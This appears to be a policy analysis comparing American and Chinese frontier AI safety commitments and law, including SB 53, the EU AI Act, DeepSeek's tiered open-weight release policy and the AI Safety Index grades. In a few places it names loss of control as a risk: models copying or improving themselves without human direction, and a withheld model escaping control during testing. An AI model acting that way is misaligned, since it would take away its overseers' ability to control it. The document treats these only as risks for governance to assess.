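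The companies' argument has some force, because in Gan's simulations a leader that slowed down with a rival close behind could raise the total risk. But any developer can point to another as its reason for not stopping. For an American company the nearest rival is usually another American company, so competition from China can't explain the whole retreat.

A developer may still act cautiously after weakening its safety promises. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic did this under a policy that promises less than its old one. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company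 also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

### California and European law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on frontier safety. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework that explains how it sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents (normally within 15 days), and regularly send the state a summary of its risk assessments for models it uses internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

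SB 53 therefore lets California punish a company for breaking rules that the company wrote itself. The law sets no minimum level of safety and gives the state no power to stop a release. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is tiny for a company such as Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

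SB 53 may not cover the best-known promises, because Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 draws on relevant parts of its voluntary policy, which also includes practices that go beyond current law (OpenAI, 2026). If the separate document is the one that counts under SB 53, a company could abandon such extra practices without breaking its statutory framework. Google DeepMind does not appear to have split its promises in this way, and the GovAI reviewer tentatively welcomes that.

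The European Union demands more. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so Chinese and American developers have the same duties there. All providers must, for example, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

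A voluntary code of practice shows companies one way to comply. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the code into a sample policy. Under the policy, a developer always assesses the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It starts assessing a model when training begins, runs lighter tests along the way and makes a full assessment before release. It generally repeats the full assessment at least every six months for its most capable model on the market. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risk acceptable.

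This covers development as well as release, which several of the voluntary policies no longer clearly do. But developers again set their own risk levels and decide what is acceptable, although the Commission can challenge their choices. The security duty also has a large exception for models less capable than one that anyone can download. As open-weight models improve, more of the weaker closed models will fall under this exception. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

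### The federal gap

As of early December 2026, Congress has not set safety requirements for frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, began testing American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Congress has not given it the power to demand a model for testing or to block a release. A CAISI test is therefore evidence that the developer cooperated, but a developer whose model wasn't tested did not necessarily break a rule.

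Several proposals would change this. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, released a new version of her FRONTIER Act in November. Hashim and colleagues report that it would set a federal minimum for AI law and treat AI that improves itself as a new category of catastrophic risk. California unveiled its own proposals the same month, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for mandatory testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The White House has advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, but in an accord rather than a statute.

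Federal law could also weaken the rules that bind these companies. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden so much state law that the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it was clearly better than passing no bill. Most of the American law that might be cited as evidence that American developers are safer comes from one state.

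### What the companies still decide for themselves

A weakness of both the voluntary policies and the laws is that the developer chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the safeguards suffice. Phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable level" have no number attached, so two companies could follow the same text faithfully and run very different risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the policy isn't much of a commitment.

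All three leading policies also let a company take its rivals' behaviour into account. If a similar model with few safeguards is already public, Google DeepMind can treat the extra risk from releasing its own as low, OpenAI can adjust its requirements, and Anthropic can argue that its models add little to the danger. A careless release in China could therefore weaken precautions in America, much as Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of racing states would predict. So could a careless release by Meta or xAI, which export controls wouldn't prevent.

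Still, the documents give some evidence about conduct, because they require developers to create records, sometimes unflattering, that outsiders can compare with later events. After its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A developer with no published policy would have had no such commitments to report breaking. The lapses were small and Anthropic chose to report them, so they can't show how often larger ones go unreported.

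## What Chinese developers have promised and what binds them

American companies made promises about catastrophic risk before legislators made some of them compulsory. In China, binding rules came first. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register their public chatbots and test them for forbidden content, but they made detailed promises about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control only much later. DeepSeek's promises date from 3 December 2026.

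### Collective promises in 2024 and 2025

Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but METR's list of published safety policies still included none from the company in December 2025. Signing therefore led to very little that an outsider could check.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments organised by an industry alliance with close government ties. They promised to make a team responsible for safety, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier risks. Much of this resembles the Seoul text, but the Chinese commitments leave out its promise to stop if a company can't keep risks within set limits. A company could meet most of them with a small safety team and a modest testing programme.

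Whether a Chinese company signed safety commitments has been a poor guide to whether it would publish a framework. Zhipu signed in Seoul but missed its deadline. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, restated the commitments in July 2025. DeepSeek did not sign this time, but less than a year and a half later it published a policy far more specific than those commitments.

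### A Chinese template

Chinese developers also had a domestic template to copy. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety and governance organisation, published version 1 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers much the same dangers as the American policies, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

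The framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model is approaching a red line. A developer can release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. If the model is between the two lines, the developer should add safeguards and restrict who can use it. If the model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

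An assessor places a model by considering where it will run, who or what might cause harm, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. For example, a model that can find flaws in software is much less dangerous on an isolated test network than after a criminal downloads it. This approach suits China's developers because many of them publish their models' weights.

No company has to follow the framework, but DeepSeek's new policy refers to red-line categories from version 2.0, according to ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek had just paid Concordia AI to assess one of its models. Concordia states in its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) that DeepSeek did not revise or veto the findings and that the fee did not depend on them. That is reassuring, although Concordia has an interest in companies adopting the framework because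 it helps write it and also sells assessments.

### DeepSeek's policy

In an older description of its models, DeepSeek wrote that it publicly releases all their weights. Its new policy makes release conditional. DeepSeek published the policy as a 12-page summary of an internal document, and the fullest account of it is Cheng (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control includes a model copying or improving itself without human direction. These are the four risks that companies must always assess under the European Union's code of practice, except that DeepSeek leaves out nuclear weapons. The policy also uses the EU's term "systemic risk". DeepSeek may have had European law in mind, since the AI Act covers Chinese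 companies too.

For each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a model that is able to deceive people is a different problem from one that is also inclined to. DeepSeek then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and how uncertain the estimate is. It also records how much the model adds to existing dangers, both by itself and in combination with other models.

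DeepSeek next puts the model into one of three tiers, separately for each area, by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Tier | The model's level in that risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse how close the risk comes to a red line, apply safeguards, consider a staged release, and get the ethics committee's approval |
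| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Show through a red-line analysis that a safety margin remains, document the margin internally, and get the ethics committee's approval |

At L3, DeepSeek keeps the weights private by default. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release, and can instead postpone it, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

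DeepSeek needs separate approvals to host a model and to publish its weights, because its guardrails work only on its own service. Before publishing any weights, it must test the model in all four areas without those guardrails. For L2 models, it also prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. For example, it filters the training data. Users can't switch this filtering off, but further training may teach the model some of what was left out.

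DeepSeek's ethics committee oversees all this. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts.

### One model through the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model, M, and scores its dangerous abilities in each area from 0 to 100. The scores below are invented and simplify the real process, which relies on expert judgment.

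| Risk area | Strongest open model | Best closed model | M | M's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 55 | 75 | 62 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 70 | 85 | 66 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 72 | 58 | L2 |

DeepSeek could start by offering M through its website. If its filters catch nearly all requests for help with attacks, and the other tests go well, it may approve hosting.

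Before M's weights are released, testers turn off the filters and repeat the tests. M's ability to manipulate people needs no further analysis, because a model that is better at it can already be downloaded. M's chemical, biological and loss-of-control risks each need a red-line analysis, extra safeguards and the committee's approval.

In the fourth area, cyberattacks, M without filters can break into a typical company's network with little human help, and the analysis shows no clear margin below the red line. So the weights stay private, even though M is unremarkable in the other three areas. A policy based on M's average score might have missed this risk, since M is weaker on average than the best closed model.

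Suppose six months pass and M doesn't change. An American company launches a closed model that scores 90 on cyberattacks, so M drops to L2. M still needs a red-line analysis, but the special rule for L3 no longer applies. Then another developer publishes the weights of a model that scores 84. M drops to L1 for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek no longer needs a red-line analysis in that area, even though M is as good at breaking into networks as it was when DeepSeek held it back.

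### What follows from moving thresholds

A reasonable argument for this is that if criminals can already download a model that scores 84, withholding one that scores 82 may protect hardly anyone, and defenders would lose a useful tool. DeepSeek similarly argues that open weights benefit security teams, which can run them on their own machines.

The argument holds only if the two models are close substitutes. M might be cheaper to run, easier to retrain, or better at one kind of attack than the overall comparison suggests. A larger number of dangerous models also gives attackers more chances to find one that suits them. DeepSeek could catch some of these problems through its record of combined risk, but only if its staff keep that record carefully for L1 models, which get the least scrutiny.

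A bigger problem is that if several developers adopted DeepSeek's tiers, the least careful company outside the group would determine how much analysis they all had to do. Suppose a company with no safety policy published a model well past any sensible red line for biological weapons. Every weaker model would then count as L1 in that area, even if it was also past the red line.

American policies have a milder version of this problem, since they also let companies take rivals' behaviour into account. But their thresholds depend mostly on what a model can do, so a model that crosses one stays across it even if a rival releases something stronger. The company may still relax its response. DeepSeek compares a model with its rivals earlier in the process, to decide which checks the model needs. DeepSeek's red lines could provide a fixed limit, but L1 models don't need a red-line analysis.

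Selective slowing could also make the policy's strictest rule nearly irrelevant. If chip controls hold DeepSeek back while American companies continue, the leading closed models will pull further ahead and DeepSeek's models will seldom reach L3. Suppose the best closed model reaches 110 on an extended version of the same scale, and DeepSeek reaches 90. DeepSeek's model would be more dangerous on cyberattacks than M was when it counted as L3, yet it would only be L2. L3 therefore can't be relied on to hold back the weights of a developer that other policies keep behind the frontier. The controls might still reduce risk overall, because without them DeepSeek might have reached 100.

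American restraint would have the opposite effect, because the comparison is with closed models that people can use, not with stronger ones that companies keep internal. If Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models lasts and other American companies do the same, that frontier will stay where it is. DeepSeek would then reach L3 sooner, which could automatically make its rules stricter, at least on paper.

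The tier DeepSeek assigns its own models also depends on how it measures its rivals. It can test a closed American model only through its developer's service, where guardrails may block dangerous requests. If DeepSeek counts those refusals as inability, it will underestimate the frontier and put its own models in too high a tier, which errs on the side of caution. It would be more worrying if DeepSeek overestimated a rival relative to its own model, either by relying on the rival's advertised scores or by giving its own model less time and fewer tools in the tests.

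### What DeepSeek decides for itself

DeepSeek has set no fixed numerical limits, so a reader of its policy can't tell how many successful break-ins, or how much help with a pathogen, would put a model over a red line. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek also hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. DeepSeek only has to record the margin internally, so outsiders can't judge whether it is large enough.

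However, DeepSeek has promised to publish more than it used to. Every general-purpose model will come with a model card, a short document that describes it. The card must confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risks the assessment covered, summarise the results, including any outside tests, and give the reasons for release. Outsiders could then notice a missing test or a weak justification, even if they can't check the whole argument. They can also easily tell whether DeepSeek keeps its promise by checking whether each new release has such a card.

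The committee's independence is harder to judge. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be separate from the teams that manage releases. But the committee that decides on releases includes people from the model, product and operations teams, who may want the release to go ahead. China's 2023 trial rules on ethics review require many organisations doing sensitive research to have a committee of at least seven, and call for members from outside the organisation. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size, but it invites outsiders only when it sees a need. American companies haven't solved this problem either. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can overrule its safety group.

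DeepSeek's licence may also weaken the policy. According to Cheng, the policy relies partly on licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of harm. But DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT License, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use. If DeepSeek keeps that licence, its terms can restrict customers of its own service but will do little to restrict people who download the weights. Criminals would ignore the terms anyway, so this matters more for companies that build products on DeepSeek's models.

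DeepSeek's remedies concern release. It can delay or change a model, whereas OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical level, and the Shanghai and Concordia framework calls for suspending development in some cases. A dangerous model that DeepSeek keeps private could still escape control during testing, help to build its successor, or be stolen. DeepSeek promises to protect its weights and infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access, and keeping weights private protects the public only if that security holds.

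Liu doubts that companies will follow such policies strictly when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's policy was two days old on 5 December, so it has no track record yet. The first test will come when DeepSeek wants to publish an L2 or L3 model and the analysis is unfavourable.

### What the other Chinese developers have

ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's policy as China's first frontier-risk policy designed specifically for open-weight models. Z.ai, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax had no policy on METR's list at the end of 2025. The industry-wide commitments are no substitute for a company policy, because they don't state what a company will do when it finds a dangerous ability.

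This makes DeepSeek a poor stand-in for other Chinese developers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) appeared on the same day TechNode reported that Alibaba had released another Qwen model for download. DeepSeek's conditions don't apply to Alibaba. If Alibaba or Moonshot publishes the strongest open model in some risk area, that will raise the level below which DeepSeek can skip a red-line analysis.

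Some companies may do more safety work than they disclose. In 2025 DIGITIMES, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks but had not published its scope or timing. Experts told the newspaper that the authorities' vigilance about AI threats encourages companies to be discreet, to avoid damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit, said that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, publish risk reports partly to help them raise money.

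Whether a company publishes its safety work therefore depends partly on the incentives in its country. An American company can impress investors and customers by describing a model's dangerous ability and explaining how it contained the danger, while a Chinese company that did the same might attract a regulator's attention. If a Chinese company has published no safety framework, that is good evidence that it has made no public promise, but weaker evidence that it does no testing.

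### Registration, content tests and labels

Chinese law requires more of developers than their voluntary promises suggest. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, this covers nearly every general-purpose chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system with its local offices, and they can keep an unregistered service off the market. California's SB 53 does not give California this power over launches.

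A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that companies must test for, from political content that the state forbids to discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must show that at least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

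The standard also covers training data. A company must sample each source before using it and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful by the standard's definition. These numbers are more precise than almost anything in the American frameworks. Regulators can check a company's result against a required figure, but not against a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize".

The numbers don't measure catastrophic risk, though. The 2024 standard told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it gave no test or pass mark for any of those dangers. So a company could spend months training its chatbot to avoid forbidden political subjects without learning whether the model can attack a power grid.

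Refusal training may carry over from one subject to another, and systems that filter political content can also filter questions about explosives. The benefit is probably smaller for open weights, which users can retrain and run without those filters. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use, and they weren't written to address foreign downloads.

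Researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba have pointed out some of these weaknesses, according to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025). They said that the registration system remains opaque to developers even as it grows, and that exemptions for open-source AI, which benefit their own companies, could create risks without proper monitoring.

Since September 2025, Chinese companies have also had to label AI-generated content with a notice that people can see or hear, such as a caption on a video, and with identifying information embedded in the file. These labels help people recognise fakes and investigators trace them, which addresses part of what DeepSeek calls harmful manipulation. They don't stop a model from helping an attacker write code, because the attacker has no reason to keep the label.

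### Guidance in place of an AI law

China's official guidance covers more frontier risks than its binding rules do. A standards committee linked to the Cyberspace Administration published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, the second a year later and the third in September 2026. According to tech360.tv, the second version warned that open-sourcing foundation models would spread their flaws, make repairs harder and help criminals train malicious models. So Chinese officials had recognised the main danger of open weights more than a year before DeepSeek set conditions for releasing them.

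The framework is advice, however, so companies can legally ignore it. It may have more influence than similar advice would in the United States, because Chinese regulators often turn guidance into standards and then expect companies to meet them when they register. The content tests went through a similar process when the committee's 2024 technical document became a national standard in 2025. A requirement to test for dangerous capabilities could be introduced the same way, but it would have to go much further than the framework, which warns about the risks without making tests compulsory or setting consequences for failure.

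A general AI law could have made the obligations clearer. China's cabinet, the State Council, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. China has since continued to issue narrower rules and standards. Like the United States, it has no national law that sets a minimum level of safety for the most capable models.

Beijing could still act quickly. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses how the government might respond when a Chinese company matches Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. It cites a July 2026 Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such limits could keep powerful weights off the internet even if the developer had no safety policy. Like American export controls, they could also have little to do with safety and be meant to keep a valuable technology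 from rivals.

### Whether the rules make Chinese developers safer

The Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers criticised American companies for retreating from their promises to pause, has argued that regulation gives Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. This is plausible for labelling and registration, which apply to careful and careless companies alike, and for the reporting of some incidents. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, while SB 53 normally allows 15 days for critical safety incidents. But the Chinese rule covers events such as data leaks and network attacks, and it's unclear whether it would cover a model that misbehaves in a private test.

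SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, argues that a Chinese laboratory can obey every rule without running a single dangerous-capability evaluation. The firm also found published safety results for very few Chinese models, though China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes that companies may have tested more of them privately.

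The two views are compatible. A Chinese company could register its chatbot, pass the content tests, label every image and report a data leak the same afternoon. It would then have answered to the state more often than most American developers have to, but it wouldn't break Chinese law by never checking whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. A large American developer that had never checked would struggle to comply with SB 53, because its framework could be weak but would have to cover catastrophic risk.

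Chinese law may well be stronger than American law on fraud and fake videos. American developers have more relevant obligations on the harms that matter most to the comparative-risk premise, although they set most of the limits themselves. The gap is narrower for companies that sell in Europe, because the AI Act binds Chinese and American developers alike. It is widest for a Chinese company that publishes its weights, has no policy like DeepSeek's and stays out of the European market.

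## Counts of safety disclosures and expert report cards

Chinese law doesn't require developers to test for the most dangerous abilities, so it matters whether they do so voluntarily. SemiAnalysis tried to find out by counting how often Chinese companies publish safety results. The Future of Life Institute asks experts to grade American, Chinese and European companies on one scale. Chinese developers do badly on both measures, but both depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

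### 31 results for 857 models

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. A release passed if SemiAnalysis found a published safety-evaluation result for that specific model. Only 31 releases (3.6%) passed, and nine (1.1%) had a result at or before launch, according to China Economic Review. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 releases.

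By subtraction, 13 releases had some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. Including them would raise the share only to about 5%, so the strict matching rule makes little difference.

Twenty-two of the 31 results appeared after launch, which is at least as worrying. A company can still use a late result to add guardrails to a model it hosts, but the result is much less useful for open weights that people have already downloaded. However, a company may have run the tests before launch and written them up afterwards.

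SemiAnalysis's total of 857 models makes the rate look worse than a count of only major models would. That is about 95 models per company in less than six years, so the total almost certainly includes many smaller versions and models for narrow jobs. If a company releases one model in six sizes and publishes a safety test of only the largest, it has tested the version most likely to be dangerous, but its rate is one in six.

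Counting families of related models instead of individual models would raise the rate, but it would probably still be low. If families averaged five models, there would be about 171 families, and at most 18% would have a published result. For half to have one, families would need to average about 14 models, and each of the 31 results would have to come from a different family.

Pooling also hides differences between companies and between years. A company that releases 200 models counts 20 times as much as one that releases ten, so the rate mostly describes the most prolific companies. The rate also combines recent models with models from 2021, three years before the Seoul commitments. A rate for 2026 alone would be better evidence about today's developers.

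The biggest problem for the comparative-risk premise is that there appears to be no American count made by the same rule. American companies would surely do better on their flagship models, for which the leading ones routinely publish safety results. But a count of everything released since 2021 would also include the many small and specialised models from Google and Meta. The 3.6% is good evidence that Chinese developers publish little, but without a matching American figure we can't say how much more American developers publish.

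### How the AI Safety Index is made

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the two countries directly. The institute publishes it twice a year, and the fourth edition, from summer 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. These cover, for example, whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether employees can safely report problems.

The institute's staff first collect company documents, news reports and scores on standard safety tests. For this edition, they stopped collecting on 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which included questions about outside testing and models used only inside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral did not.

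Seven outside experts then grade the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Robert Trager, who co-wrote several of the models of racing discussed earlier; and Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert grades the domains they know about, from F (worth 0) to A+ (worth 4.3), and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains.

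So the four indicators on existential safety, which concern plans for controlling extremely capable AI, together count as much as the ten on information sharing. Someone who cares mainly about loss of control might want a very different weighting. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. We therefore can't conclude anything from a difference of a few hundredths of a point.

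The institute has tried not to mark Chinese companies down just for working under a different system. For each domain, it gives the experts a summary of the relevant Chinese laws, standards and drafts. It suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their government expects different things of them. It also concludes that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect regulation and not their own leadership on safety, so the ratings already include some credit for Chinese law.

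### Two Chinese companies ahead of xAI

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
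| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. If you pair each American company with each Chinese one, the American company scores higher in 13 of the 15 pairs. By this measure, Chinese developers are less safe than American ones on average.

The two exceptions are Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both score higher than xAI. Anthropic scores 2.01 points higher than xAI, almost twice the 1.04-point gap between the national averages. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for most of the American advantage, since Meta and xAI average just under 1, about a quarter of a point above the Chinese companies' average.

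Judging by these scores, chip controls would benefit the more careful developer if they helped Anthropic finish ahead of DeepSeek, but the less careful one, by a small margin, if they helped xAI finish ahead of Z.ai.

The changes since winter are harder to interpret. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and only Meta rose. But the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and Trager had joined the panel, so a company could fall one step without changing its behaviour. xAI and DeepSeek each fell two steps, which is harder to attribute to the new indicators and panel member alone.

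DeepSeek's score is also out of date. It received an F for safety frameworks because it had not published one, but in December it published the policy described earlier. If the experts gave that policy the C- they gave Meta's, DeepSeek's overall score would rise by at most 0.28, to about 0.75, which is above xAI's summer score. Publishing the policy would be enough to produce this increase, even if DeepSeek had not changed any of its tests.

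Six of the nine Chinese companies that SemiAnalysis counted have no grade: ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun. The institute mainly chooses companies with models near the top of a public leaderboard, but it also wants every major region represented. DeepSeek had no model in the leaderboard's top ten when the institute chose in April 2026, but it was kept for one more edition. The average grade of three companies is a weak basis for judging a country's developers, especially when one of the three was nearly left out. The index also omits some American developers, including Amazon and Microsoft.

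The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Perhaps companies with more safety work to describe are more willing to answer. Answering also helps a company's score directly, because it gives the experts more evidence and is one of the 37 indicators. The effect can't be very large in every case, because Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud didn't, yet they got the same score.

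### Where the national gap comes from

The institute publishes only letter grades for each domain, so the rough averages below come from converting those grades to numbers on the institute's own scale. The averages run a little low because the institute seems to round down when it assigns overall grades. For example, xAI's overall score of 0.65 became an F, which converts to 0.

| Domain | Indicators | American average | Chinese average |
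|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 10 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Existential safety | 4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Current harms | 9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The two countries are almost level on current harms. This domain relies most on how models behave and least on what companies write about themselves. It includes four sets of standard safety tests, protection of users' privacy and the record of serious incidents. Because the scores are rounded, the true difference could be anywhere from a Chinese lead of 0.2 to an American lead of 0.5. Even an American lead of 0.5 would be much smaller than the gap on frameworks.

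That doesn't mean the models are equally safe. DeepSeek did badly on the standard tests. Lawsuits over users' deaths lowered some American grades, and American companies may face more scrutiny from courts and journalists than Chinese ones do. The domain also has little to do with catastrophe.

Risk assessment is much more relevant to the premise. The American companies have their largest lead in this category, and all three Chinese companies received an F. The leading American developers publish evaluations of model versions without refusal training, and they add software tools to bring out a model's full abilities. They also use outside testers and pay people who find safety flaws. The experts found little or nothing comparable from the Chinese companies.

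The Future of Life Institute found large gaps in even the best American practice. No company had run a controlled experiment on whether the flagship model the institute graded helps people do serious harm. Almost none had independent experts check its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, so its staff could have been using a dangerous model before the testing was done. One expert warned that companies present their products as safer than the alternatives, even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

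That is most obvious in existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. The experts found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leaders, which scored higher mainly because they do more research and support outside researchers. If loss of control is the main worry, the index gives little reason to feel safe with any of these companies in the lead.

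None of these grades takes account of how powerful a company's models are, so a better grade doesn't necessarily mean less risk.

### Judging companies by what they publish

In February 2026, Chinese industry insiders argued that their companies deal with AI risks in their own way and that outsiders shouldn't judge them through a Western lens. The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* reported the argument shortly before several Chinese companies were due to release major models. China Daily, a state newspaper, made a similar complaint in October in *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026).

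The complaint is partly right about the index. One information-sharing indicator gives companies credit for reporting to the G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China. Another gives credit for signing the European Union's code of practice, and a third for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could do none of these things and still test its models carefully.

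But these indicators can't explain the national gap. On the converted grades, the gap is about 1.1 points with or without the whole information-sharing domain, because the Chinese companies are also behind in most other domains.

The Chinese industry commitments that DeepSeek signed in December 2024 also promise transparency about what frontier models can and can't do (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so it is hard to call openness a purely Western standard. Someone who criticises DeepSeek for publishing few results is holding it to a standard it accepted in China.

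Grading companies by Chinese standards instead could give a company a high safety grade for suppressing political criticism. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that standards written in the name of AI safety also help the Communist Party control information.

Opinions do differ about loss of control, though. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining the people responsible. A Chinese company that expects the state to step in may see less need for a plan of its own. State intervention could work if the system is running in a Chinese data centre and the authorities notice in time. It seems much less likely to work for open-weight models, which may be running on computers all over the world. The index's experts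 described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

The stronger objection is that a company can test its models without telling anyone. SemiAnalysis accepts that Chinese companies may have done so. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and it has to assume that official company reports are true. Its index can therefore score a careful company too low because it publishes little, or a careless one too high because its reports are well written.

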